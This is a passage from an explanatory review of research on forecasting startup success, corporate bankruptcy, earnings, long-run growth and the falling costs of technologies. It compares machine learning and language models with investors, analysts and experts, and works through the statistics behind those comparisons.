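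Bissoto also compared the programs with the top quarter of investors. The programs were better than these investors at picking future public companies in most rounds, but not in the two earliest, pre-seed and seed. In most rounds, they were slightly worse at predicting whether a company would raise money again. The comparison is demanding because some investors probably reached the top quarter by luck.

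These results may still contain some hindsight. If a company raised money in 2011 and went public in 2018, the training data seems to count it as a success, although an investor in 2012 couldn't have known it would go public. Bissoto also found that programs could beat random picking using only features of the company's name, such as its length. For Series D rounds, this raised precision from 18% to 26%. Names may contain real clues, but a company that changed its name before going public might appear in the data under its later name.

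The programs' advantage grew until about 2015 and then flattened or declined. Bissoto suggests that investors had begun to use similar tools and that competition among them removed the easy gains. As evidence, he notes that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft took part in 1.2% of the funding rounds of future public companies before 2016 and 6.25% afterwards. These shares represent only 34 rounds in the earlier period and 37 in the later one, and nobody outside the three companies knows how much machine learning influenced their choices.

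The decline may simply be because many recently funded companies hadn't had time to go public. When Bissoto trained and tested the programs only on rounds from 2016 to 2020, their forecasts improved for Series A to C and got worse for later rounds. This evidence doesn't establish that startups are becoming harder to predict as more investors use these tools, though that is plausible.

Bissoto's programs had no description of what each company did. In *A fused large language model for predicting startup success*, Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs (2025) measured how much such a description adds to a forecast. They used Crunchbase data from the end of 2015 to forecast whether each of 20,172 American startups would raise money, be sold or go public in the next five years. BERT, an early language model from Google, converted each startup's description of itself into a list of numbers. A second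 program combined these numbers with facts about the founders, the industry and past funding.

The descriptions raised balanced accuracy from 72.0% to 74.3%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the program predicted correctly, so a rule that rejects every venture scores 50%. Precision rose from 56% to 60%, and recall fell by about one point. Most of the accuracy came from ordinary facts rather than the descriptions.

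"Success" in this test usually meant raising more money, which 32% of the startups did, while 3.1% were sold and 0.4% went public. The program correctly flagged 82% of the companies that went public, but each test included only 17 such companies.

Maarouf and colleagues also report a return on investment of 723%, but this is not a realistic estimate of what an investor would earn. They assume that every success multiplies a company's value by about 15, even if the company only raised another funding round, so the figure depends only on the model's precision (the share of its predicted successes that did succeed). Picking startups at random returns 403% on the same assumptions.

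### Correcting for the real base rate

A venture fund makes most of its money from a few companies that grow very large, and Chen and colleagues use founder profiles to test whether models can identify them. Their $500 million threshold is high. A French company needed only about €2.1 million in annual revenue to be in the top 1% of Lyonnet and Stern's 2010 group.

The base rate of success in *VCBench* is 9%, compared with a real rate of 1.9%, so the published precision figures need correcting. GPT-4o's precision was 29.1% and its recall was 16.2%. Out of 1,000 founders in the test, 90 would be successful, and GPT-4o would find an average of 14.6 of them. At 29.1% precision, it would make about 50 picks, of which 35.5 would be wrong. Those wrong picks are 3.9% of the 910 unsuccessful founders, which is the model's false-positive rate.

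A group of 1,000 real startups has 19 winners and 981 losers. If GPT-4o's recall and false-positive rate stay the same, it finds 3.1 of the winners and wrongly picks 38.3 of the losers. Its precision is then 3.1 out of 41.4, or 7.4%. In general,

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

where b is the base rate, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. The same calculation for some of the other models gives:

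| Model | Precision in the test | Precision at a 1.9% base rate | Picks per 1,000 startups | Winners found, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 21% | 3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 19% | 4 | 0.8 |
| o3 | 42.4% | 13% | 11 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 7.4% | 41 | 3.1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 17.2% | 3.9% | 287 | 11.2 |

The top venture firms' early picks succeed 5.6% of the time, and six of the nine models that Chen and colleagues tested exceeded that rate. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of what current models could do.

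The correction assumes that unsuccessful startups in the real world resemble those in the test, but *VCBench* leaves out middling companies, whose founders are probably harder to tell from winners. GPT-4o would lose its lead over the top firms if its false-positive rate rose from 3.9% to 5.3%. That would happen if, for example, a fifth of real startups were middling companies and GPT-4o picked 11% of them, which is quite possible given that it picks 16% of the giants.

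The models may have recognised some founders, which would inflate their results. The test could also understate their performance, because some companies from 2017 or 2018 that it counts as failures may have needed more time.

DeepSeek-V3 has a much bigger lead but made far fewer picks. Chen and colleagues split the founders into six groups, and across all six the model made 42 picks, of which 24 (57%) were right. The published 59.1% is an average over five groups, because the model picked nobody in the sixth. The model wrongly picked 18 of 8,190 unsuccessful founders, a false-positive rate of 0.22%, which gives the 21% in the table. With so few picks, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 12% to 32%.

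Even the bottom of that range is twice the top firms' 5.6%. A bigger concern is that the model may have recognized some of the startups, which in the worst case could account for about 10 of its 24 correct picks. Without those, its precision at the real base rate would be about 13%. A fund would also have to show the model roughly 1,800 startups to find one giant, so the model could be a useful second opinion but would find too few companies to fill a portfolio.

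There is more direct evidence that o3 recognized some founders. When asked to identify 300 founders from one of the six groups, it got 4.3% right. It had picked only about 1% of that group as winners, so it may have recognized several of its picks. When Chen and colleagues gave it profiles that hid the founders' names but not their employers or universities, its recall rose from 7.0% to 20.6%. They suspect that recognition explains more of the increase than the extra detail does.

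### A test without hindsight

Csaszar and colleagues had models rank 30 Kickstarter projects while the fundraising was still going on. They collected all the forecasts between October 31 and November 2, 2025, and put them in a public archive before anyone knew the outcomes, so the models' accuracy can't come from having seen those outcomes in training. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rank correlation of 0.74 and, given two projects, chose the one that raised more money 79% of the time, compared with 67% for the best investor and 56% for the crowd of managers.

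The gap between Gemini and the crowd is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001). The gap between Gemini and the best investor is less certain, because a gap that large would appear about 6% of the time if the two were equally good (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, and the best of 20 is more likely to owe its score to luck than the best of three investors. But luck is unlikely to fully explain Gemini's result, because several versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71. In a second set of 26 projects, which only models ranked, the correlations were slightly lower and mostly the same models did well.

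The human side of the test was weak. The three investors were current students or recent graduates of an MBA programme. They had worked in fields such as banking, consulting and venture capital, but nobody had shown that they were good at picking startups. They also had a harder task than the models, because each investor ranked all 30 projects in one sitting while the models compared two at a time. Csaszar and colleagues chose pairwise comparison for the models partly because ranking a long list is prone to error, so the difference in method may explain some of the gap. The managers did compare pairs, but each judged only three.

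The written summaries also left out the pictures that backers see, which may have removed some of what people are good at judging.

Averaging the ranking from Gemini, the best model, with the best investor's ranking gave a correlation of 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. People and models might still do better by discussing a project together, which the test didn't include.

The biggest limitation is that the outcome is money raised within weeks. The 30 projects each raised between $10 and $481,926, and the largest raised more than a third of the total. Predicting which projects will attract backers takes skill and is useful to someone planning a crowdfunding campaign. But a project can raise a lot of money and never deliver a product, and nobody yet knows which of these projects will become lasting businesses.

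### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model used | What counted as success | Horizon | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and Sansone | Survey answers, ability tests | Survival, jobs, sales, profits | 3 years | Judges who read the business plans |
| Lyonnet and Stern | Survey answers | Revenue | 5 years | Investors' actual choices |
| Bissoto | Funding history, investors, company name | Going public | Varies | Mainly random picking |
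| Maarouf and colleagues | Company profile and description | New funding, sale or listing | 5 years | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Founder's career and education | Becoming a giant | 8 years | Top firms' actual investments |
| Csaszar and colleagues | 500-word summary | Money raised | Weeks | Managers and three MBA-trained investors |

Forecast horizon can't be the main reason the French and Nigerian results differ. Longer horizons should make forecasting harder, yet the French forecasts looked two years further ahead and were much more successful. The French program selected from almost every kind of new company, including many that never intended to grow, while the Nigerian programs selected from ambitious people who had already passed a screening. The French result is the better guide for a venture fund searching a whole country for companies to approach, but when the fund's partners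 choose among ten finalists, they should expect something closer to the Nigerian result.

The outcome being forecast matters at least as much. The best results without hindsight are for fundraising, which depends on how people react to a pitch. Revenue depends on customers, and a sale or listing also depends on the state of the market and the investors' own efforts. Using the same companies and survey answers for both outcomes, Lyonnet and Stern's program beat venture capitalists on revenue but only tied with them on sales and listings.

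Extra information improved forecasts little, if at all. In Nigeria, a forecast using 566 facts was no more accurate than one using a single ability test, and on Crunchbase, adding company descriptions raised balanced accuracy by about two points. The judges had the most information, 13,000 words per applicant, but it did not measurably improve their forecasts. The plans may have contained little that mattered, or the judges may have rewarded good writing. Giving a language model the same plans could help show which explanation is right.

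The comparisons with humans are the weakest part of this research. None of the six studies had experienced venture capitalists and a strong model judge the same startups from the same information, then waited years for the results. The closest substitute is the top firms' 5.6%, which reflects more than forecasting skill. GPT-4o's corrected 7.4%, based only on anonymous career histories, would be impressive if it held up among real startups, but nobody has shown this yet.

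## Forecasting the earnings, growth and survival of established firms

An established company has years of accounts and often a share price, which are better evidence of its prospects than a founder's career history is for a company that doesn't exist yet. These data are most useful for forecasting whether a company will fail within a year, because it usually shows signs of running short of money before it runs out. They are less useful for forecasting earnings several years ahead, and least useful for forecasting which companies will keep growing fast.

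### Failure

The best-known bankruptcy formula is the Z-score from Altman's *Financial Ratios, Discriminant Analysis and the Prediction of Corporate Bankruptcy* (1968). Altman compared 33 American manufacturers that went bankrupt with 33 that didn't, and looked for the mix of financial ratios that best separated them:

Z = 1.2A + 1.4B + 3.3C + 0.6D + 1.0E

A is working capital (short-term assets minus short-term debts), B is the profit kept in the business over the years, C is this year's profit before interest and tax, and E is sales, all divided by total assets. D is the market value of the shares divided by total liabilities. A score below 1.81 signals likely bankruptcy, and a score above 2.99 signals safety.

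Suppose a company has $100 million in assets, $10 million in working capital, $20 million in retained profit, $8 million in annual profit and $120 million in sales. If its shares are worth as much as its liabilities, it scores 2.46, in the uncertain middle range. If the profit then becomes an $8 million loss, the shares lose two thirds of their value and nothing else changes, the score drops to 1.54.

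With accounts from the year before bankruptcy, the formula correctly classified 31 of the 33 failures and 32 of the 33 survivors. With older accounts, it identified 72% of the failures two years ahead, 48% three years ahead, 29% four years ahead and 36% five years ahead.

Even the one-year result overstates how reliable the formula's warnings would be in practice, because half of the companies in Altman's sample went bankrupt. If only 1 in 100 companies fails in a given year and the formula keeps the same error rates, about 24% of its warnings will be right. That is still 24 times the overall failure rate, which makes the formula very useful to a bank deciding which borrowers to examine, but most companies with low scores would survive the year. Altman also calculated the error rates on the companies used to build the formula, so it would probably make more errors on new ones.

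Later models estimate a probability. In *In Search of Distress Risk* (2008), Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi used a logistic model, which adds up weighted facts about a company and converts the total x into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Their inputs included profit, debt, cash, and the share price's recent returns and volatility (how much it fluctuates). Unlike Altman, they used monthly data on all listed companies, so the probabilities reflect how rare failure is. Their forecasts also got weaker as the horizon lengthened. A company's size, its volatility and the ratio of its market value to its book value became relatively more important, probably because these change slowly, while last month's share return is little help in predicting a failure three years away.

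Machine learning predicts bankruptcy one year ahead more accurately than older formulas do. Barboza, Kimura and Altman (2017), in *Machine learning models and bankruptcy prediction*, tested several methods on North American companies from 1985 to 2013. A random forest was right 87% of the time, compared with 69% for a logistic model and 50% for Altman's original method. But because bankruptcy is rare, accuracy means little, and a lender would need to know the precision and recall.

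### Earnings one and two years ahead

Banks and brokers employ analysts to forecast the earnings of listed companies, so earnings forecasting is one of the few areas where programs have long been compared with paid professionals. For *Man versus Machine Learning*, Van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira (2023) built a program to check analysts' forecasts from 1986 to 2019.

The program is a random forest of 2,000 decision trees. Each tree splits companies into groups with similar earnings. In one example, the tree first separates companies whose past earnings per share were above about 5 cents from the rest. It then splits the higher earners by share price and the others by whether they had lost more than 66 cents a share. Each tree's forecast for a company is the average past outcome in the company's final group, and the forest averages the forecasts of all its trees. The inputs are 67 financial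 ratios, past earnings, share prices and returns, four measures of the economy and the analysts' forecasts.

Each month, van Binsbergen and colleagues retrained the program on the latest year of data, or the latest two years for two-year forecasts. They also used economic figures as first published, before any revisions.

The average forecasts and outcomes, in dollars per share, were:

| Forecast | Analysts | Program | Actual | Analysts too high by |
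|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter ahead | 0.319 | 0.290 | 0.291 | 10% |
| Two quarters ahead | 0.376 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 16% |
| Three quarters ahead | 0.413 | 0.343 | 0.341 | 21% |
| One year ahead | 1.320 | 1.194 | 1.167 | 13% |
| Two years ahead | 1.771 | 1.384 | 1.387 | 28% |

The first three rows show forecasts of a single quarter's earnings, and the last two show forecasts of a whole year's. In both groups, analysts were more optimistic at longer horizons, while the program's forecasts were close to actual earnings on average.

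But being right on average is different from being right about each company. At two years, the program's average squared error was 1.897, only about 6% below the analysts' 2.009. A much simpler correction would have done slightly better. Analysts' two-year forecasts were too high by 38 cents on average, and subtracting a constant bias from every forecast reduces the average squared error by the square of that bias:

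2.009 − 0.384² = 1.862

Nobody could have known in 1986 that 38 cents was the right amount to subtract. The bias also jumped during the internet bubble and the financial crisis, so subtracting an amount based on earlier years would have worked less well. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the program's advantage in accuracy came from being less optimistic in general. Share returns are better evidence of its ability to tell which companies' forecasts were most inflated.

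### Why most programs lose to analysts

*Expectations Matter*, by Campbell, Ham, Lu and Wood, tested a wide range of machine learning designs and found that 80% failed to beat analysts. An earlier version in Ham (2024), *Topics in Financial Forecasting Through Machine Learning*, describes 3,024 designs, covering the choices that previous researchers had made. Each design forecast either the next quarter's earnings or annual earnings about two years ahead.

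The most important choice was how to penalise the program's errors during training. Suppose five companies look alike, but four earn $1 a share and the fifth loses $11. A program that minimises squared errors will forecast the average, a loss of $1.40, for all five, whereas one that minimises absolute errors will forecast the median, a profit of $1, and be exactly right about four of them. In Ham's tests, minimising absolute rather than squared errors reduced the average error by 6.3% of the share price, which is slightly more than typical annual earnings of about 6%.

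Tuning the program on data from after its training period, instead of on a random mix of years, also helped, as did having it forecast the analysts' error instead of the earnings. If analysts expect $2 and the program predicts that they are 30 cents too high, the final forecast is $1.70. The most accurate program did this with boosted trees, where each new decision tree is trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. According to *Expectations Matter*, its corrections depended mostly on analysts' past errors about the company, how high their current forecast was and the company's share price.

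Without analysts' forecasts as inputs, none of the six best versions Ham tried could beat analysts at forecasting the next quarter, and only one could at two years. Analysts talk to managers and follow industry news, and a table of ratios contains little of what they learn. But this information loses its value quickly. De Silva and Thesmar (2024), in *Noise in Expectations*, found that analysts beat statistical forecasts in the short run but lose to them in the long run, as the analysts' information advantage fades and their bias and random errors grow.

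The random forest built by van Binsbergen and colleagues beat the analysts, but Ham's did not when he gave it the analysts' forecasts and had it predict two-year earnings directly. The studies may disagree partly because they scored errors differently. Van Binsbergen and colleagues squared errors in dollars, which gives great weight to a few huge misses, while Ham used absolute errors as a percentage of the share price. A model that avoids the worst misses can score better on the first measure while doing worse on ordinary companies.

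Ham split the 30 years of data into decades and found that the same main design choices worked best in each one. A few designs will do well by luck when someone tries thousands, but this consistency makes luck an unlikely explanation for the best program.

The model's advantage is small for the companies that make up most of the market's value. For a $10 share, it reduced the average error in two-year forecasts by about 6 cents. The reduction was 17 cents for the smallest fifth of companies but less than 1 cent for the largest fifth, which made up 87% of total market value.

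The advantage has also shrunk, to about 3 cents per $10 share in the decade to 2020. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* (Frank, Gao and Yang, 2023) reports that programs had a squared error 7% lower than analysts' over 1986 to 2019, but that analysts did better than the programs after 2013. The researchers think this is because analysts had started using machine learning themselves, after a popular free software library made it easy. To check, they looked up the education of 858 analysts. After 2013, those with degrees in subjects such as statistics or computer science began revising their forecasts more like the programs did, while the others changed only a little. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers couldn't see which software the analysts used, but it suggests that analysts' forecasts are no longer a purely human benchmark.

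### Earnings up to five years ahead

Frank and colleagues give a simple model of why forecasts weaken with time. A company's accounts reflect its real earning power plus noise, such as a one-off sale or a warehouse fire. Let z be how far this year's figure is above or below average. The best forecast for h years ahead, also measured from the average, is

forecast = ρ^(h−1) × β × z, where β = ρ × S / (S + N + λ)

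Here ρ is the share of an advantage in earning power that lasts from one year to the next, S is the variation in real earning power, and N is the variation due to noise. The extra penalty λ makes the program's forecasts more cautious, which reduces errors when data is scarce.

Suppose ρ is 0.8, S is three times N, and λ is zero. If a company earns $1 a share more than average this year, the best forecast is that it will earn 60 cents more than average next year and 25 cents more in five years. The forecast shrinks because some of the dollar was probably luck, and competitors will probably take some of the rest.

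Actual forecasts lose accuracy in a similar way. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Earnings Forecasts* (Hess, Simon and Weibels, 2023) uses American company accounts from 1988 to 2023, but not analysts' forecasts or share prices. It averages the forecasts of four machine learning programs, which were given 579 facts about each company, and compares that average with the average of four traditional formulas that use only a few facts. The "variation explained" is zero for a forecast that gives every company the average earnings and 100% for a perfect forecast.

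| Years ahead | Variation explained by programs | Variation explained by formulas | Programs' typical error, as a share of the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 42% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 34% | 29% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 29% | 24% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 21% | 18% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 16% | 13% | 4.7% |

The programs lost about a quarter of their remaining accuracy with each extra year. At five years, their typical error was almost as large as a typical company's annual earnings. They explained more than the formulas at every horizon, but the difference at four and five years could be due to chance.

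The patterns the programs found were also mostly fairly simple. A linear formula using the 20 most important facts reproduced 94% of the variation in their one-year forecasts and about 90% in their five-year forecasts. More complex patterns mattered most for companies at the beginning or end of their lives, which were also the hardest to forecast.

Longer forecasts relied less on the income statement and more on the balance sheet. The income statement, which covers a year's sales, costs and profits, accounted for 66% of total importance in one-year forecasts and 47% in five-year ones. The share of the balance sheet, which lists what a company owns and owes, rose from 19% to 37%. The importance of net income, the final profit figure, fell by half.

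Hess and colleagues suggest that net income is a less reliable guide to the distant future because managers can manipulate it more easily than other figures. They don't rule out the more ordinary explanation that net income includes one-off gains and losses. These are of little use in forecasting profits five years later, when a factory or a large debt may still be there.

These five-year results leave out companies that went bankrupt before the fifth year, because they have no fifth-year earnings to compare with the forecast. Even an accurate earnings forecast applies only if the company survives, so a lender or investor also needs a forecast of whether it will fail. Accuracy fell sharply around the 2009 financial crisis, and the five-year forecasts took several years to recover.

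### Growth over five years and more

Growth is harder to forecast than the level of earnings. A large, profitable company will probably still be large and profitable in five years, but its present size doesn't help much in predicting how much it will grow.

In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok studied how often American companies sustained high growth. Only a few did so for many years. Long-term earnings growth was no more persistent than expected by chance, and a wide range of company characteristics did little to predict it. Analysts' long-term growth forecasts were too optimistic and added little predictive power.

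In *Catching Gazelles with a Lasso*, Coad and Srhoj (2020) tested whether earlier forecasts of company growth had been weak because they used too few variables. They applied the lasso, a method that starts with a very large number of variables and drops those that don't improve the forecast, to detailed records of Croatian and Slovenian companies. Companies with low inventories, more short-term debt and recent growth in staff were more likely to grow quickly. Even with so many variables to draw on, the model scored only about 10% on a scale where 0% means it does no better than the base rate and 100% means perfect forecasts.

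Analysts have to forecast growth much further ahead than this. To value a company, many of them estimate its cash flows for a few years and then assume that it will grow at a constant rate forever. If C is the next year's cash flow, r the return that investors require and g the permanent growth rate, the value of everything from then on is

value = C / (r − g)

With a required return of 8%, raising g from 2.2% to 3% increases this value by 16%. Knowledge at Wharton quotes finance professor Marius Guenzel as saying that more than 70% of a company's estimated value typically comes from cash flows beyond the next five to ten years. A small error in g can therefore matter more than a large error in next year's earnings.

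Décaire and Guenzel (2024), in *What Drives Very Long-Run Cash Flow Expectations?*, collected more than 40,000 permanent growth rates from analysts' reports on about 8,000 companies in 49 countries. These rates averaged 2.2% a year, while analysts' forecasts for the next three to five years averaged 13%. The two kinds of forecast were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.08. Analysts apparently don't expect the companies that grow fastest over the next few years to grow faster than others in the long run, which is consistent with what Chan and colleagues found.

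The permanent rates predicted growth. When analysts gave one company a rate one point higher than another's, that company later grew about half a point to one point faster per year, depending on the period. Guenzel says the link still held a decade later, while short-term forecasts had lost most of their predictive power.

This need not contradict Chan and colleagues, because a real link can be too weak to be much use for a single company. Décaire and Guenzel report that the forecasts explained 34% to 60% of the variation in growth, but this was for averages across many companies, where individual surprises largely cancel out. Some of the differences between analysts' forecasts also had nothing to do with the company. Analysts whose home countries had grown quickly expected more growth from companies in distant countries too.

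Successful companies have often grown much faster than 2.2% a year, but no company can outgrow the economy forever, because it would eventually become larger than the economy. *Long-run Growth Rates in Discounted Cash Flow Models* uses American data from 1926 to 2017 to estimate that existing companies grow about two percentage points a year more slowly than the economy, before adjusting for inflation. If the economy grows by 4% a year, existing companies would grow by about 2%, close to the analysts' average of 2.2%.

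Records of past growth also leave out many failures. Décaire and Guenzel found that nearly 1 in 4 North American listed companies since 1950 had gone bankrupt, at an average age of 9.4 years. Their calculation excludes companies that disappeared for other reasons, such as takeovers. Growth rates calculated only from long-lived companies are therefore too optimistic.

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found in *Long Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations* that when analysts were unusually optimistic about the long-term growth of large American companies, investment and share prices rose at first. Earnings growth then fell short of expectations, and markets and the economy shrank within one to two years.

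### How long a winning streak luck can produce

Suppose that each of 1,000 companies tosses a coin once a year, and heads puts it in the more profitable half. About 31 of them will get heads five years in a row, and one will probably get heads ten years in a row. Its managers would no doubt give a business writer reasons for its success, even though it was due to chance.

Real profits are more stable than coin tosses, because a company keeps most of its customers, brands and factories from year to year. Suppose instead that a company in the more profitable half has a 70% chance of staying there for another year. Of the 500 companies that start there, the number still there after ten years, without a break, is

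500 × 0.7⁹ ≈ 20

These 20 companies are no better than the others in the top half. A company that has been there for ten years has the same 70% chance of staying another year as one that arrived last year, so once we know a company is in the top half, its earlier record doesn't improve the forecast.

In *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?* (2012), Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed tested whether luck could explain companies' long runs of high performance if a company's rank in one year affects its chances in the next. They ranked American companies by performance for each year from 1965 to 2008 and calculated how often companies moved from one rank to another. They then simulated many companies that moved between ranks at those rates, with no lasting differences between them, and counted how many had long runs near the top.

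More real companies had long runs of success than a simulation based on luck alone produced, so some companies do seem to have a lasting advantage. But luck could easily explain the records of many of the companies celebrated in well-known books on business success. The results for any one company are much less certain, and the test doesn't show whether a real advantage came from a patent, a protected market or the chief executive.

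It also relies on hindsight. By the time a company's record is long enough to rule out luck, an investor has missed much of its success, and the company's advantage may be about to end.

### When success is already in the price

A correct forecast that a company will do well doesn't mean its shares are a good investment. Suppose two companies both earn $10 a share. Everyone expects Company A to earn $20 a share five years from now and Company B to still earn $10. Neither pays dividends, investors want a return of 8% a year, and in five years each share will sell for 15 times its earnings. Investors will therefore pay about $204 for a share in A today and about $102 for one in B.

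If A then earns only $18, its earnings have grown by 80%, but its shares return 5.7% a year. If B earns $11, its earnings have grown by 10%, but its shares return 10.1% a year. A forecaster who said A would be the more successful company was right, but an investor who bought A on that forecast did worse than one who bought B. An investor makes money from a forecast only by disagreeing with the market and being right.

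There is good evidence that expectations of earnings move stock prices. De la O and Myers (2021), in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, found that surveyed forecasts of earnings growth explained at least 63% of the changes in the price-to-earnings ratio of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Short-term expectations mattered more than long-term ones. Li and Wang (2023), in *Valuation Duration of the Stock Market*, similarly conclude that investors know little about cash flows more than a year away. They argue that prices rise relative to the next year's dividends because investors accept lower returns, not because they have good news about distant growth.

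Both studies are about the whole market, so they don't show that investors are equally ignorant about every company. But they don't rule out that someone who could forecast five years ahead would know things that prices don't yet reflect.

At shorter horizons, some of analysts' optimism affects share prices. Each month, van Binsbergen and colleagues sorted companies into five groups by how far analysts' forecasts exceeded those of the researchers' program. The group with the least optimistic forecasts returned 1.32% a month on average, while the most optimistic group lost 0.14%. Companies with inflated forecasts also tended to issue more new shares, perhaps because their managers knew the shares were overpriced.

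A gap of nearly 1.5 points a month is very large, but an investor would have had to trade often to earn it, because most of it came in the first few months after sorting. The figures also don't subtract trading costs, and they cover only the years up to 2019. *Expectations Matter* finds that investors already correct for most of analysts' predictable errors, though prices can take up to nine months to adjust fully.

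Shares in companies close to failure are an even clearer case of a good forecast that investors seemed to underuse. Campbell, Hilscher and Szilagyi found that since 1981 shares in the companies most likely to fail had given unusually low returns, although investors should demand higher returns for such a risk. Investors had apparently paid too much for these shares, even though the warning signs were in the published accounts and share prices.

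## Forecasting the direction of innovation

When Stellantis and General Motors dropped hydrogen fuel cells in 2025, they relied on forecasts about the technology as well as about their own sales. Forecasts of innovation cover four questions: how fast a known technology will get cheaper, which research topics will grow or combine, whether a particular project will work, and which breakthroughs will happen. They have been most accurate for costs and least accurate for breakthroughs.

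### How fast a known technology gets cheaper

Gordon Moore of Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = C × e^(−kt)

C is today's cost and k is the rate of decline. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, makes cost depend on experience instead of time:

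cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production (everything made so far), and B and w are constants. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). According to Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%*, each doubling of the world's solar capacity has cut panel prices by about a fifth, which makes w about 0.32.

Suppose a solar panel costs $1 per watt, capacity doubles every two years, and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. After ten years and five doublings, Wright's law gives a cost of 0.8⁵ dollars, or about 33 cents per watt. Moore's law, fitted to the same history, assumes the cost falls by about 11% a year and also gives 33 cents. But if capacity doubles only twice in those ten years, Wright's law gives 64 cents, while Moore's law still gives 33 cents.

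*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) back-tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A law that combined the two fitted the past well but forecast so badly that the researchers left it out of the final comparison.

The two laws performed similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, as in the first half of the solar example. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their forecasts usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, so averaging them would probably improve accuracy very little.

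Moore's law and Wright's law have very different implications for a decision. If Moore's law is the true cause, solar panels get cheaper whatever anyone does, whereas under Wright's law a government can make them cheaper by buying more. Forecasting accuracy can't settle which is the cause. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, cite a study of World War II production which indicates that extra demand did lower prices, even though a simple time trend predicted costs about equally well.

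### How the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a cost forecast is likely to be. In their version of Moore's law, the logarithm of the cost, y, changes each year by a steady drift μ plus a random shock n:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it. There are two sources of error. Random shocks pile up over time, and a small mistake in the drift repeats every year. If K is the size of a typical shock and τ is the number of years ahead, then

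typical error in y = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

For a technology whose yearly shocks are about 10%, this means that a forecast will typically be wrong by the following factors:

| Years ahead | Drift estimated from 5 changes | Drift estimated from 16 changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.96 |

Farmer and Lafond checked this against 6,391 back-tested forecasts, each based on six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the average squared error was about twice what the formula gives. Bad years tend to follow one another, so they added a correction. At the longest horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast, though few series were long enough to test this well.

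The test uses some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no clear decline over the full record. One was nuclear electricity, which got more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known to leave it out. Farmer and Lafond report that changing the selection of technologies made little difference to the basic results, but an investor choosing a young technology doesn't know whether its costs will clearly decline.

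Their solar forecast had no such advantage, because it was made before the outcome was known. Their trend falls from 82 cents per watt in 2013 to about 30 cents in 2023 and 15 cents in 2030. The error formula implies roughly a two-thirds chance that the 2030 price will be between 5 and 42 cents, and they gave a 5% chance that it would be no lower than in 2013. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the typical cost in 2023 at 26 cents in 2020 dollars. Adjusted for inflation, this is somewhat below the trend but well within the expected error. This is only one technology, but few forecasts of innovation have been checked and found accurate eight years after publication.

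Experts have done worse than such formulas. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts of energy technology costs from various past years with the actual costs in 2019. The models' middle forecasts were closer than the experts', and their ranges included the actual cost more often. Almost all technologies improved faster than both the experts and the models expected. Experts have sometimes been too optimistic as well. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades.

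### When a trend should bend

A single trend can hide parts that behave differently. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that the cost of wind turbines has fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, while the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation, haven't fallen. Larger turbines produce cheaper power but are probably harder to install.

Suppose a turbine and its installation each cost $700 per kilowatt. If the turbine gets 4% cheaper each year and installation stays the same, the total will be about $950 after 25 years. If the total instead fell by 3% a year, as wind's overall cost has in the past, it would be about $650. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050, approaching a floor of about $35.

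The cost of solar panels and the other costs of solar power have each fallen by about 12% a year. The forecast for 2050 is $8 under Moore's law and $12 to $15 under Wright's law. The Wright's law forecast is higher because solar can't keep growing at its present rate. If it did, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036.

Young technologies have much less production history, and forecasters must decide how to divide it. *The structure of technological learning* examines this problem for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. A forecaster has to decide whether a factory in one country benefits from production experience in another, and whether one design benefits from experience with another. Different reasonable answers produce materially different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate. A company betting on cheap hydrogen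 therefore couldn't rely on one experience curve, and even a good cost forecast wouldn't predict how many people would buy hydrogen vans.

### Which research topics will combine

To forecast new research topics, researchers often represent a field as a network. Each point is a concept, such as "neural network" or "image processing", and a link joins two concepts once they appear together in a paper's title or abstract. A model then estimates which unlinked pairs will become linked. Two concepts that have never appeared together but both appear with many of the same other concepts are good candidates.

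Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, built a network of 64,719 concepts from 143,000 papers on AI. They compared ten methods of forecasting links between concepts one, three and five years ahead. The best methods used hand-picked features of the network, such as how many neighbours a concept has, and beat methods that learned features from the data.

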